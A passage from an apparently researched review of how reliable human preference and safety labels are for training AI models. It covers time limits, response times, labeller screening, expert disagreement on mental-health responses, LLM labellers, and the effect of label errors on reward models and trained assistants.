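Time limits seem to matter less when people only need the gist. Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, asked 48 people, nearly all of them students, whether documents were relevant to a search topic. Their accuracy was 70% with a limit of 15 or 30 seconds and 72% with 60 seconds, and the differences were not significant. But the limits put little pressure on most judgements, since people ran over the 15-second limit on only 18% of documents and took an average of 17 seconds when they were allowed 60.

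Accuracy was similar across the time limits, but the mix of mistakes changed. People wrongly called 30% of irrelevant documents relevant under the shortest limit and 23% under the longest. They recognised slightly fewer of the relevant documents when they had more time, though this could be due to chance. If safety labellers behaved the same way, hurried ones would flag more harmless responses as unsafe. This would matter most in a dataset where nearly all the responses are safe.

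A time limit may even improve judgements. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, found that crowdworkers judged search results better with a time limit than without one, and best with 25 to 30 seconds. A limit might discourage people from doing something else at the same time. But some of the comparisons kept the total paid time fixed, so each document received 25 judgements with a 6-second limit and only three with a 50-second limit. The best limit in those comparisons therefore depended on the value of extra judgements as well as extra time. The best limit would probably be different for texts of another length.

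In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people working without AI help took 63 seconds per decision when they saw no timer and 41 seconds when they did. Their accuracy was 58% without the timer and 59% with it, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a change of about 12 points. The results are clearer in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), where people with enough time were better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance. Even there, time accounted for only about 6% of the variation in overall scores not explained by other factors.

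More time doesn't guarantee that people will find mistakes. The 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a study in which people missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time.

None of these experiments varied how long people had to choose the more helpful or more harmless of two responses. So they can't show whether labellers choose better in 90 seconds than in 20, or how much any benefit from the extra time depends on the pair.

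### Why a slow choice may be a close call

The time a labeller takes can also carry information about the preference itself. Psychologists often explain this with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gradually gathers evidence about two options. The running total drifts towards the better option, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses A when the total reaches a barrier at a, and B when it reaches −a. If A is better than B by u, then

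P(the person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average decision time = (a / u) × tanh(au), or a² if u = 0

Here the function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score gap of 2au, so the model makes the same predictions about choices as an ordinary reward model and also predicts time. The table gives examples for a = 2, with time in seconds.

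| Score gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 seconds |
| 2 | 88% | 3.0 seconds |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.9 seconds |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1.3 seconds |

When the gap grows from 4 to 6, the choices hardly change, but the decision time falls by almost a third. Decision time is therefore most informative about strong preferences, where nearly everyone chooses the same option. It also depends on the barrier. A more cautious labeller has a higher barrier and decides more slowly but more consistently, so a slow choice could come from either a close pair or a cautious labeller.

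*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the model to measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another. It counts each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, then divides the average choice by the average decision time to estimate u/a. The paper builds this estimate into an algorithm that asks a person a series of questions and tries to find their favourite option within a fixed time.

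Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant's data and used it to simulate that person's answers. The version of the algorithm that used response times picked the wrong favourite less often than versions that used only choices. In a separate test on artificial data, response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. But the simulated people followed the model exactly, so the gains show what response times could add if real people behaved that way. The researchers warn that response times from crowdworkers may be unreliable because their attention varies.

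Echenique and Fallah (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, extend the theory with a method that also works with other models of how people decide. Reading time is a more practical problem. The drift-diffusion model separates decision time from the time a person needs to take in the options, which researchers often treat as constant. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that in language tasks this reading time may depend on the text. In the table, people make an obvious choice less than three seconds faster than a toss-up, while normal reading time for the pairs in de Langis and colleagues' sample ranges from 13 to 208 seconds, so a small error in estimating reading time could hide the whole effect.

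### Response times in real preference data

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by using only the order of response times within groups of similar judgements, such as those by the same labeller. Their method trains a reward model to give larger score gaps to the pairs that a labeller judged faster. In tests with simulated choices and response times, it performed as well as an ordinary reward model while using 61 to 83% as much data.

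The researchers also applied the method to real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which four labellers judged each pair, and concluded that time was not a useful signal of preference strength there. Agreement among the four labellers worked better, raising the reward model's score by 3 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

MultiPref may have been poorly suited to detecting the effect, because its labellers also rated how strong their preference was and gave reasons, and the recorded times included this extra work. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying datasets with simpler tasks. Until someone does, the case for using response times in preference labelling rests mainly on simulations and on evidence from other kinds of choice.

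### Why recorded time is a poor measure of care

Difficult pairs take longer, so slow judgements can look less accurate even when the extra time improved them. Suppose labellers spend 30 seconds on easy pairs and are right 90% of the time, and spend 90 seconds on hard pairs and are right 60% of the time. If they hurried, they might spend 20 seconds on easy pairs and be right 88% of the time, and spend 60 seconds on hard pairs and be right 52% of the time. Extra time improves accuracy on both kinds of pair, but anyone who compared fast judgements with slow ones without accounting for difficulty would conclude that it lowers accuracy.

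De Langis and colleagues' data fit this pattern. Workers who disagreed had spent slightly more time on each word than those who agreed (338 milliseconds compared with 315). Rereading was more common among workers who agreed, while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. Both take extra time, but going back and forth may be a sign of indecision.

Practice can make labellers faster without making them careless. Recorded times include breaks, so a labeller who took three minutes over a judgement could have been reading carefully or taking a phone call.

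Time is only weakly related to quality in some other labelling tasks. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers answered questions about what appeared in videos. Those who took longer found slightly more of what was there (a correlation of 0.23), but their answers about what they had found were hardly more likely to be correct (0.04). *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) reports that unusually fast or slow workers are typically less accurate, and that the relationship between time and quality varies by item.

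### Minimum times

An employer can still use very short times to identify labellers who could not have read the text. But a fixed minimum time works poorly for preference pairs because they vary so much in length. Thirty seconds is enough to read only a third of the average pair, but is more than twice as long as the shortest pair needs. A minimum of half the normal reading time would be 7 seconds for the shortest pair in the sample and 104 seconds for the longest.

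It also matters whether the employer enforces the minimum or checks the times afterwards. If the page won't let anyone continue for 30 seconds, a careless labeller can look away until the button appears, and the recorded time will no longer show that they rushed. Checking afterwards keeps this evidence, at least until labellers learn about the check. De Langis and colleagues instead excluded judgements in which people had read less than 10% of the words, which removed 1.9% of them. This tests reading more directly but requires mouse tracking.

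Removing fast judgements can also bias the labels. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), people rating AI answers about climate gave high ratings faster than low ones. This was partly because they had to identify specific problems when they gave low ratings, but the pattern also held among ratings that didn't require this. A filter that removed the fastest ratings would therefore remove a larger share of the high ratings than of the low ones. In preference data, it could remove easy pairs and leave a larger share of close ones. None of these studies compared preference labels collected with and without a minimum time.

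### Fatigue and order

The survey of problems with RLHF lists declining attention among the causes of labelling mistakes. This is plausible, but an employer can't learn from it how many pairs someone can judge before quality drops. The project that limited work on peer reviews to six hours a day did so as a precaution and did not compare different limits. De Langis and colleagues' workers judged only ten pairs each, too few to show much fatigue.

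Labellers also improve with practice, which can hide the effect of fatigue. *Much Ado About Time* found that quality improved as workers became familiar with the task, and people judging search results tend to do worst on their first couple of documents. If labellers improve over the first hour and tire in the fourth, their average accuracy could be the same in both halves of a shift. An employer would need to compare shorter periods to see either change.

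De Langis and colleagues randomised which of the two responses appeared on the left and found no sign that workers favoured either side. Workers on long shifts might still start to favour one side as they tire, but random placement would stop this from consistently benefiting one model.

Employers could measure fatigue by randomly assigning some pairs to be repeated early in a shift and others late. They would need about 1,100 repeated pairs in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in repeat consistency from 80% to 75%. A large labelling company could collect that many in a few days, but a research team with three labellers probably could not.

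## Screening, instructions and expert knowledge

Employers can also try to improve labels before the work starts by choosing labellers carefully and telling them clearly what to look for. Papers often describe their labellers as "qualified" or "expert". Depending on the paper, this can mean that the labellers held degrees, had passed a test of the task, or knew the subject they were judging.

### What "qualified" can mean

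A degree and a passed screening test don't always go together. A degree shows that someone has studied, but usually not that they have studied the subject of the responses. A screening test shows that someone can give the employer's answers on a sample of the work. A crowdworker with no medical training might pass the test by learning the employer's rules, and a psychiatrist might fail it by disagreeing with those rules.

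Some papers call labellers "experts" even though they were not trained in the subject. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a large set of "expert comparison data" about safety. The labellers were the 70 crowdworkers in the Peking University project, who had passed an English test and a screening test. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) calls 20 people experts because each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They were likely to read English well, but the questions were about everyday topics and needed no special knowledge.

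### Two weeks of rejected work

*BeaverTails* describes its screening and training in unusual detail. A labelling company tested about 200 candidates for the project and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of the test. The crowdworkers judged responses to deliberately provocative questions. At first, they decided whether each response was safe and then ranked the responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness, all in a single pass.

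The researchers rejected every batch for the first two weeks, and the company urgently asked for meetings. Workers and researchers disagreed about what makes a response to a harmful question harmless, especially about whether a false statement counts as harm and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. Much of the ranking data was unusable, because harmlessness rankings mean little when people can't agree on which responses are safe.

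Ji and colleagues split the labelling into two stages. Workers first checked each response against 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk of any kind. They then ranked the responses with the safety labels visible, always placing safe responses above unsafe ones.

The written guidelines dealt with the disputed cases. A false statement counted as unsafe only if it concerned personal safety, law or morality. The examples include a false claim that Ukraine held a presidential election on January 6, 2021, which counted as safe, and a claim that eating 4,000 mg of salt is fine if you limit other sources, which counted as unsafe.

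Throughout the labelling, the company's inspectors reviewed the work, and the researchers then sampled at least 10% of it and accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

Ji and colleagues credit the two-stage design with an increase of about 15%. If they mean percentage points, that is somewhat more than half of the total improvement. But the workers were also gaining experience, and the company was passing their questions to the researchers almost daily. Nobody kept using the old design for comparison, so the effect of the new design is hard to separate from the effects of practice and feedback.

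The screening test poorly predicted agreement on the real work. Every labeller had matched the researchers on at least 90% of the test, but agreement on the real work began at 60% to 70%. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If the test had 20 questions, someone who typically matched the researchers 65% of the time would have had only about a 1% chance of passing. The test items were probably clearer than the real ones, or the researchers' standards became more specific once they saw real disagreements.

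### Agreeing with the researchers and with each other

The rise to about 90% shows that workers learned the researchers' standard, but it doesn't show that their labels were right. For example, the guidelines required a neutral stance on most political questions, so a worker who thought some of those questions had a right answer would have had to set that view aside or fail inspection. Ji and colleagues did not demand perfect agreement, partly because doing so could have added more of the researchers' biases to the data.

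The workers agreed much less often on preferences than on safety. In the larger version of the dataset, where several people judged each response, they agreed on 81.7% of safety labels, 62.4% of helpfulness preferences and 60.9% of harmlessness preferences. Agreement was slightly higher on helpfulness than on harmlessness, the reverse of what He and colleagues found.

These figures suggest that the 90% agreement with the researchers applies mainly to safety labels. If errors are independent, that rate implies 82% agreement between workers, almost exactly the figure for safety. By the same calculation, workers who agree on only 61% to 62% of preferences would match a common standard about 75% of the time at best. The quality control may therefore have been much less effective for the preference pairs than the 90% figure implies.

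Anthropic chose its select workers for their writing and left "helpful" and "harmful" largely undefined. Its researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, close to the 61% to 62% among the *BeaverTails* workers, who took a screening test and were given long guidelines. The comparison is loose because the responses were different and Anthropic's figure includes researchers, but it provides no evidence that detailed rules greatly increased agreement on preferences.

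The ranking rules may explain why. When two responses were similarly safe, workers were to prefer the one with more objective evidence, a more balanced view, less legal risk and less ambiguous wording. They were also to rank a response with more practical guidance above a bare refusal. These qualities can conflict, since a longer answer may give more guidance but carry more legal risk. In hard cases, workers were to use their best judgement.

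### Screening for agreement

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tried to find Mechanical Turk workers who could judge summaries of articles reliably. All 200 applicants lived in the United States, had more than 1,000 approved tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99%. They read instructions on six criteria, including grammar and faithfulness to the article, and then judged three summaries. Despite their records, 62 failed an attention check that told them to ignore the task and select particular answers.

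Only 26 applicants did well enough to continue. The next stage took about an hour and tested whether they would keep going through ten longer tasks, and 12 finished. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of those 12 workers.

Eight of the 12 then completed a new set of 30 tasks, scoring how much information one summary shared with another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080, which is close to chance, for 276 unscreened workers. Taking the median scores of random groups of five raised the unscreened workers' alpha only to 0.188. Keeping only workers who had spent long enough on the page and completed at least three tasks made almost no difference.

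The screening found workers who agreed with each other, but it is unclear whether their judgements were correct. On a random sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the screened workers' median scores and those of experts was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. The true correlation could therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their process doesn't guarantee correctness and suggest checking for it separately.

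They also report that the screened workers agreed with each other more than three language researchers did on the longer tasks. The highest kappa for any pair was 0.55 among the workers and 0.268 among the researchers. This comparison favours the workers, because the 12 workers form 66 pairs and the three researchers form only three. The highest of 66 values will usually be greater than the highest of three, even if the two groups are equally consistent.

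Screening by agreement can also remove people who see things differently. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recruited eight people on Prolific to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They dropped one who failed the attention checks and another who passed them but seldom agreed with the others about whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. Dropping the second person would have raised agreement whether that person had misunderstood the task or had an unusual but reasonable view of what counts as negative.

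The six labellers still differed widely. All of them passed every attention check in the main round, but they called between 16% and 37% of comments anti-immigrant. The strictest labeller was about 40 percentage points more likely than the others to object to comments about welfare and economic competition, but judged clear-cut comments much as they did. This looks more like a different reading of the rule than a lack of attention.

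### Asking a clearer question

Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten people whether comments were anti-immigrant. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.175, and the labellers were inconsistent about where criticism of immigration policy ended and hostility towards immigrants began. The researchers then split the question in two, asking labellers first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed those groups negatively. Agreement on the resulting label was 0.49 on one set of comments and 0.43 on another.

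The improvement can't be attributed to the questions alone, because the researchers had also recruited new people and removed two of them. Splitting the question helped to locate the disagreement. Agreement was between 0.57 and 0.59 on whether a comment referred to immigrants, but lower on whether it portrayed them negatively.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares labels from the same people before and after their instructions changed. The researchers, three PhD students with training in political science, labelled 100 texts according to whether each discussed the domestic politics of a rival country. Their alpha was about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions, with rules on what to include and how to treat mixed cases, and alpha rose to 0.64 when they labelled the same texts again.

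Some of this rise may have come from practice, since the researchers had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves. But several language models also agreed more with the researchers under the new rules, reaching an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Practice is less likely to explain the models' improvement, so the new wording probably helped. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions, which suggests that extra detail can also make a task harder to follow.

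### Noticing planted errors

A clear question helps little if the labeller doesn't notice the relevant facts. Wu and Aji tested this with answers to 40 general questions. They had GPT-4 write correct answers and versions with factual errors, spelling mistakes or poor grammar, each at lengths of about 100 and 50 words. They asked 377 Mechanical Turk workers and 20 people with master's degrees to choose between pairs of answers or call a tie.

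The results are Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A formula with the same form as Bradley–Terry converts the gap between two ratings into an expected share of wins, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows this share for four comparisons.

| Correct answer | Flawed answer | Crowdworkers' expected score for the correct answer | Graduates' expected score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
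| Long | Long, with several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short | Long, with several major factual errors | 42% | 69% |
| Long | Long, with one minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Long | Long, with poor grammar | 61% | 58% |

The crowdworkers tended to prefer a long answer full of major errors to a short correct one. The graduates did much better on major errors but hardly better on minor ones, which were mostly invented names or wrong numbers that a reader would have to look up.

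The graduates' advantage probably didn't come from specialist knowledge. One of the major errors was a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to treat stress, which most adults could reject if they read it. The graduates may have read more carefully. They took about two minutes per comparison, while the crowdworkers could submit an answer after 20 seconds. The graduates judged only 200 pairs, with about 33 involving each type of answer, so chance could explain their preference for the short correct answers, though it is less likely to explain the 83% in the first row.

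Asking crowdworkers about accuracy separately did not solve the problem. Their accuracy ratings were nearly the same for short correct answers (963) and short answers with several major errors (955). Separate questions help when people are unsure which quality to judge, but these workers knew they were judging accuracy and still missed the errors or didn't check.

### One expert and a crowd

Crowdworkers came closer to an expert's judgement in the hate-speech study. Hakimi and colleagues asked an independent specialist to label 120 comments without seeing the crowdworkers' answers. The specialist's labels matched the crowdworkers' majority labels on 88.3% of the comments.

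| Crowdworkers' votes | Comments | Specialist disagreed with the majority | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 81 | 3 | 96.3% |
| Split | 39 | 11 | 71.8% |
| All | 120 | 14 | 88.3% |

An employer could use this pattern to spend less on experts. If the specialist labelled only the 39 split comments, about a third of the 120, the final labels would differ from the specialist's on three comments instead of 14. This would work less well for planted errors like Wu and Aji's, because crowdworkers can all miss the same mistake.

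The specialist also agreed with individual crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers agreed with one another (average kappa of 0.65 compared with 0.47). We would expect this if the specialist were applying the same standard as the crowd but making fewer errors. However, the two figures come from different samples, and the specialist's sample contained a larger share of anti-immigrant comments. The study also used only one specialist, so it can't show whether another would have made the same choices.

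### Three psychiatrists, one set of responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked whether experts agree with one another. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented user messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight scales, two about harm and six about the quality of the support. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together.

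Agreement among the three psychiatrists was poor on every quality. The ICC for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.30 for "active listening". Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores would raise the range only to 0.22 to 0.56.

Much of the disagreement about boundaries came from one psychiatrist, called C in the study, who scored 92% of the responses at 2, while psychiatrist A's scores were spread across 3, 4 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which reflects a consistent difference in strictness rather than opposite opinions about which responses were better. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative value as a sign that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low, but C scored almost everything low regardless of A's score.

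The interviews help to explain the gap. C gave a high score for boundaries only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, B asked whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. B pointed out that a safe but cold response might make someone close the chat and never try again.

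Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical approaches that more training or discussion would not reconcile. They warn that averaging the scores would produce a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. On the boundaries scale, for example, a score of 4 means that the response states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed, while 2 means that it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 and a 2 average to 3, which describes a partial disclaimer in a slightly bossy response and may not match what either psychiatrist saw.

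Clearer wording on the same scale might also have removed some of the disagreement, because a response that recommends a doctor but never says it comes from an AI fits neither 2 nor 4. A and C had to decide which half of the description mattered more. Separate questions about the disclaimer and the recommendation would probably have received matching answers. The psychiatrists could then have disagreed openly about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

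### How far the psychiatrists' result goes

Three people are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would divide. Each psychiatrist represented a different approach, so differences between approaches can't be separated from differences between individuals, one of whom was strict about disclaimers. All three trained in the United States. They rated each response only once, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with themselves. They were interviewed after the ratings, and may have found good reasons for scores they gave on instinct. Jafari and colleagues describe the result as proof that such disagreement can happen and call for other panels to repeat the study.

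The ICCs may also be low partly because the responses were similar. Average scores for severity of harm were between 3.9 and 4.7 out of 5, where 5 means no foreseeable harm, so most responses were probably fairly safe. An ICC falls when the items are more alike, even if the raters are equally precise. For example, with a variance of 1 from raters and error, cutting the variance between responses from 3 to 0.4 lowers the ICC from 0.75 to 0.29. The same psychiatrists might have looked more reliable on a set that included some dangerous responses.

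One argument that C's approach was coherent rests on a misreading of the harm scores. The paper takes C's harm scores, the highest of the three, to mean that C found the responses more harmful than the others did, but high scores on the published scale mean less harm. C therefore seems to have found the responses safer than the other two did, while judging their support weaker. That is still a possible clinical view, but it differs from the one the paper describes.

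The claim that agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm also needs qualifying. The researchers measured agreement by the average distance between the psychiatrists' scores and their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 would give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67.

| Risk in the response | Average disagreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
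| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
| Colluding with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforcing hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Punishing ADHD behaviour | 0.461 |

Hallucinations ranked slightly above suicidal thoughts, and delusions ranked level with self-harm. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was 0.14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26. This gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if the researchers had planned to compare only those two risks, but it is weaker evidence if they picked a high and a low value from a list of ten. The scores also combine all eight qualities, so they include disagreement about qualities such as empathy, as well as danger.

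Agreement also depended on which model wrote the responses. The psychiatrists' average disagreement about boundaries was 0.92 points for GPT-5's responses and 0.76 for Grok 4's. Developers therefore can't assume that expert agreement measured on one model's responses will be the same for another's.

### Yes-or-no questions about psychosis

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher agreement on a similar subject, with a kappa of 0.80. Two people judged 64 responses to users who described delusions or hallucinations. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists had helped write the questions, and the researchers had reworded those that people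 disagreed on in a trial.

The two raters had no clinical training, but they applied the questions consistently after clinicians gave them guidance. If this works more widely, an employer could pay experts to write the criteria and guide cheaper labellers in applying them. Reese and colleagues are more cautious and want clinically trained raters next time.

The kappa of 0.80 may overstate how well the two people could tell one response from another, because it combines seven questions with different usual answers. Suppose the right answer is "no" 95% of the time on four of the questions and "yes" 95% of the time on the other three. Two people who answered at those rates without reading the responses would have a combined kappa of about 0.8. The real raters surely read them, and the true rates may be less extreme, but separate figures for each question would be more informative. When three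 language models voted on the answers, their agreement with the people's final labels ranged from 0.97 on whether a referral was missing to 0.34 on whether the response embellished the delusion.

The questions also settled some clinical disputes before labelling began. One marks a response as faulty if it challenges or questions the user's delusion, although Reese and colleagues also cite guidance that clinicians should encourage people with psychosis to re-evaluate their beliefs. Another treats any practical advice beyond a referral as a fault, while Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists gave higher scores for specific, feasible steps. Two raters can therefore agree perfectly that a response contains advice even if psychiatrists disagree about whether it should.

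The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to from their numbers. Raters can agree on what a response contains even when experts disagree about how good it is. The studies also differed in the number and training of their raters, the rating scale and the statistic used, so the yes-or-no format can't explain the whole gap.

In preference labelling, labellers can use concrete questions to establish that one response suggests seeing a doctor and the other doesn't, but not to rank two responses that get the same answers. Someone must also decide how to weigh the answers when one response validates a delusion and the other ridicules the user. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach in advance and keeping their ratings separate. A developer could then choose an approach, for example for a crisis service, instead of using an average.

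Missing information about the user also causes disagreement that better questions can't remove. One of the psychiatrists explained that the same response might help one patient and harm another, and that raters may imagine different people. Giving every labeller the same short description of the user would remove some of that guesswork, though the assistant would often have to respond without that description.

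### Language models on the same items

Several of these studies also had language models do the labelling, so we can compare them with crowdworkers against the same standard.

| Study | Standard | Measure | Crowdworkers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Median of several experts, 50 ratings of summaries | Correlation | 0.03 (screened workers) | 0.83 (GPT-4) |
| Wu and Aji | 20 graduates, 200 pairs of answers | Kappa | 0.08 | 0.09 (GPT-4), 0.14 (Claude-1) |
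| Hakimi and colleagues | One specialist, 120 comments | Raw agreement | 85% (average individual), 88% (majority) | 76% (Qwen3.5) |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Three PhD students, political texts | Alpha | Lower than recent models | 0.47–0.64 on clearer tasks, 0.29–0.44 on less clear ones |

Nakamura and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers on texts from 14 political science studies. All but the oldest model agreed with three PhD students about as often as the students agreed with one another. Agreement among the students (alpha) averaged 0.61 on the clearer tasks and 0.28 on the others. The crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did on both sets of tasks.

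Some features of the study may have favoured the models. The three students were the researchers, and they wrote the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, though their main findings held for three studies with original instructions written by other people. The tasks, such as deciding whether a text concerns fiscal policy, also had written rules. For two of the 14 studies, the researchers had subject specialists label some of the texts, and found no systematic sign that the specialists disagreed with the researchers more than with each other. Special knowledge probably matters less when the instructions already say what to look for.

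In the hate-speech study, by contrast, even individual crowdworkers were closer to the specialist than Qwen3.5 was. Qwen3.5 disagreed with the specialist on 29 of the 120 comments, and in 26 of those cases it labelled the comment anti-immigrant and the specialist did not. According to the specialist's notes, the model tended to find references to immigrants in vague comments and to read support for strict immigration policy as hostility. But the crowdworkers' labels cost about 8 cents each, compared with about a tenth of a cent for those from GPT-5.2, another model in the study.

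The same items were often difficult for both people and models. On the clearer political tasks, the models matched one PhD student's label 89% of the time when the other two students agreed about a text, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest having several models label everything and sending people the texts on which the models disagree. This would save a lot of expert time, but it would miss errors that the models share. If all the models mislabelled a comment criticising border policy as hostile, no expert would see it.

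## Whether better labels produce better models

A labelling error can pass from the reward model to the assistant. Researchers study this by reversing some labels on purpose or correcting labels that look wrong, then training models on each version. In nearly all of these experiments, another AI model judged the results.

### How errors affect the reward model

Like guessing, random reversals narrow the gap between two responses' scores, but the preferred response stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed. For example, reversing 20% of the labels turns a split of 80 to 20 into 68 to 32.

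In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed up to half of the 160,800 training labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% reversed. The average gap between the scores for preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

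Wu warns that developers who watch only accuracy will miss this loss. But a smaller gap is not harmful in itself. Halving every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, and in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as doubling β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which developers can adjust. A better sign of damage is how often a reward model's ranking of two responses changed. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from its counterpart trained on the original labels. With 30% reversed, it ranked 20% differently, and its scores also depended more on response length.

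Other experiments also found that reward models tolerate moderate errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when random labels replaced a quarter of the originals, and to 75.7% when they replaced half. Random labels are sometimes right, so they do less damage than reversing the same share. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that one kind of reward model reached a higher peak score with 10 to 20% of labels reversed, though the difference could be due to chance. Tolerance for errors also depends on the training method. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that ordinary reward models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, while a simpler classifier handled higher error rates better.

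*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that errors in real data probably concentrate on ambiguous prompts. Wu therefore compared reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps against reversing those on the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs did more damage, changing the smaller model's choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear pairs. This is surprising, because reversing a label on which people split 55 to 45 should remove much less information than reversing one on which they split 90 to 10. Someone should repeat the test before developers use it to decide which pairs to check.

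### How errors reach the assistant

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Picking helped less as label errors increased, and did not help at all when half of the labels were wrong. The reward models trained on corrupted labels still gave their selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer relying on those scores would have seen steady progress. A reward model trained on Anthropic's original labels judged the selected responses, so the test could not detect harm from errors already in those labels.

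Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the losses in more detail. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model's judgements as correct on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. They introduced errors into 5 to 50% of the labels and trained a smaller language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. They then counted how often the trained model's response scored higher than the same model's response before this training.

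| Share of wrong labels | Effect on the win rate |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Each extra 10 points of errors costs less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | An extra 10 points of errors can cost 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | Still above 50%, so training helps |
| 50% | Below 50%, so training does harm |

The rough conversion into error-free labels helps explain why the losses accelerate. By that measure, 10,000 labels are worth 3,600 error-free ones if 20% are wrong, 1,600 if 30% are, 400 if 40% are and 100 if 45% are.

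Anthropic's crowdworkers might have been right about 75% of the time, judging by their agreement with researchers. If so, Gao and colleagues' results imply that raising their accuracy to 85% would add less than 10 percentage points to the win rate for the same number of pairs. This estimate is rough, because the trained model had only 770 million parameters and real disagreements between labellers are often not errors.

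Gao and colleagues also compared errors spread evenly over all pairs with errors concentrated on close pairs, and found that both did similar harm at the same error rate. Wu's result differs partly because he reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas Gao and colleagues' labels on close pairs were unreliable but still slightly favoured the better response.

*Elephant in the Room* used human judges to test whether better reward models produce better assistants. Three postgraduates, paid five cents a judgement, compared responses from four assistants with the preferred responses in Anthropic's data. Each assistant was trained with a different reward model. The assistant whose reward model best matched a cleaned set of labels (78% accuracy) won 80% of its comparisons and lost 2%. The one with the least accurate reward model (46%) won 51% and lost 25%. Better reward models seem to produce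 responses that people prefer, but the four reward models came from different developers, so label quality may not explain the differences.

### Relabelling Anthropic's data with GPT-4

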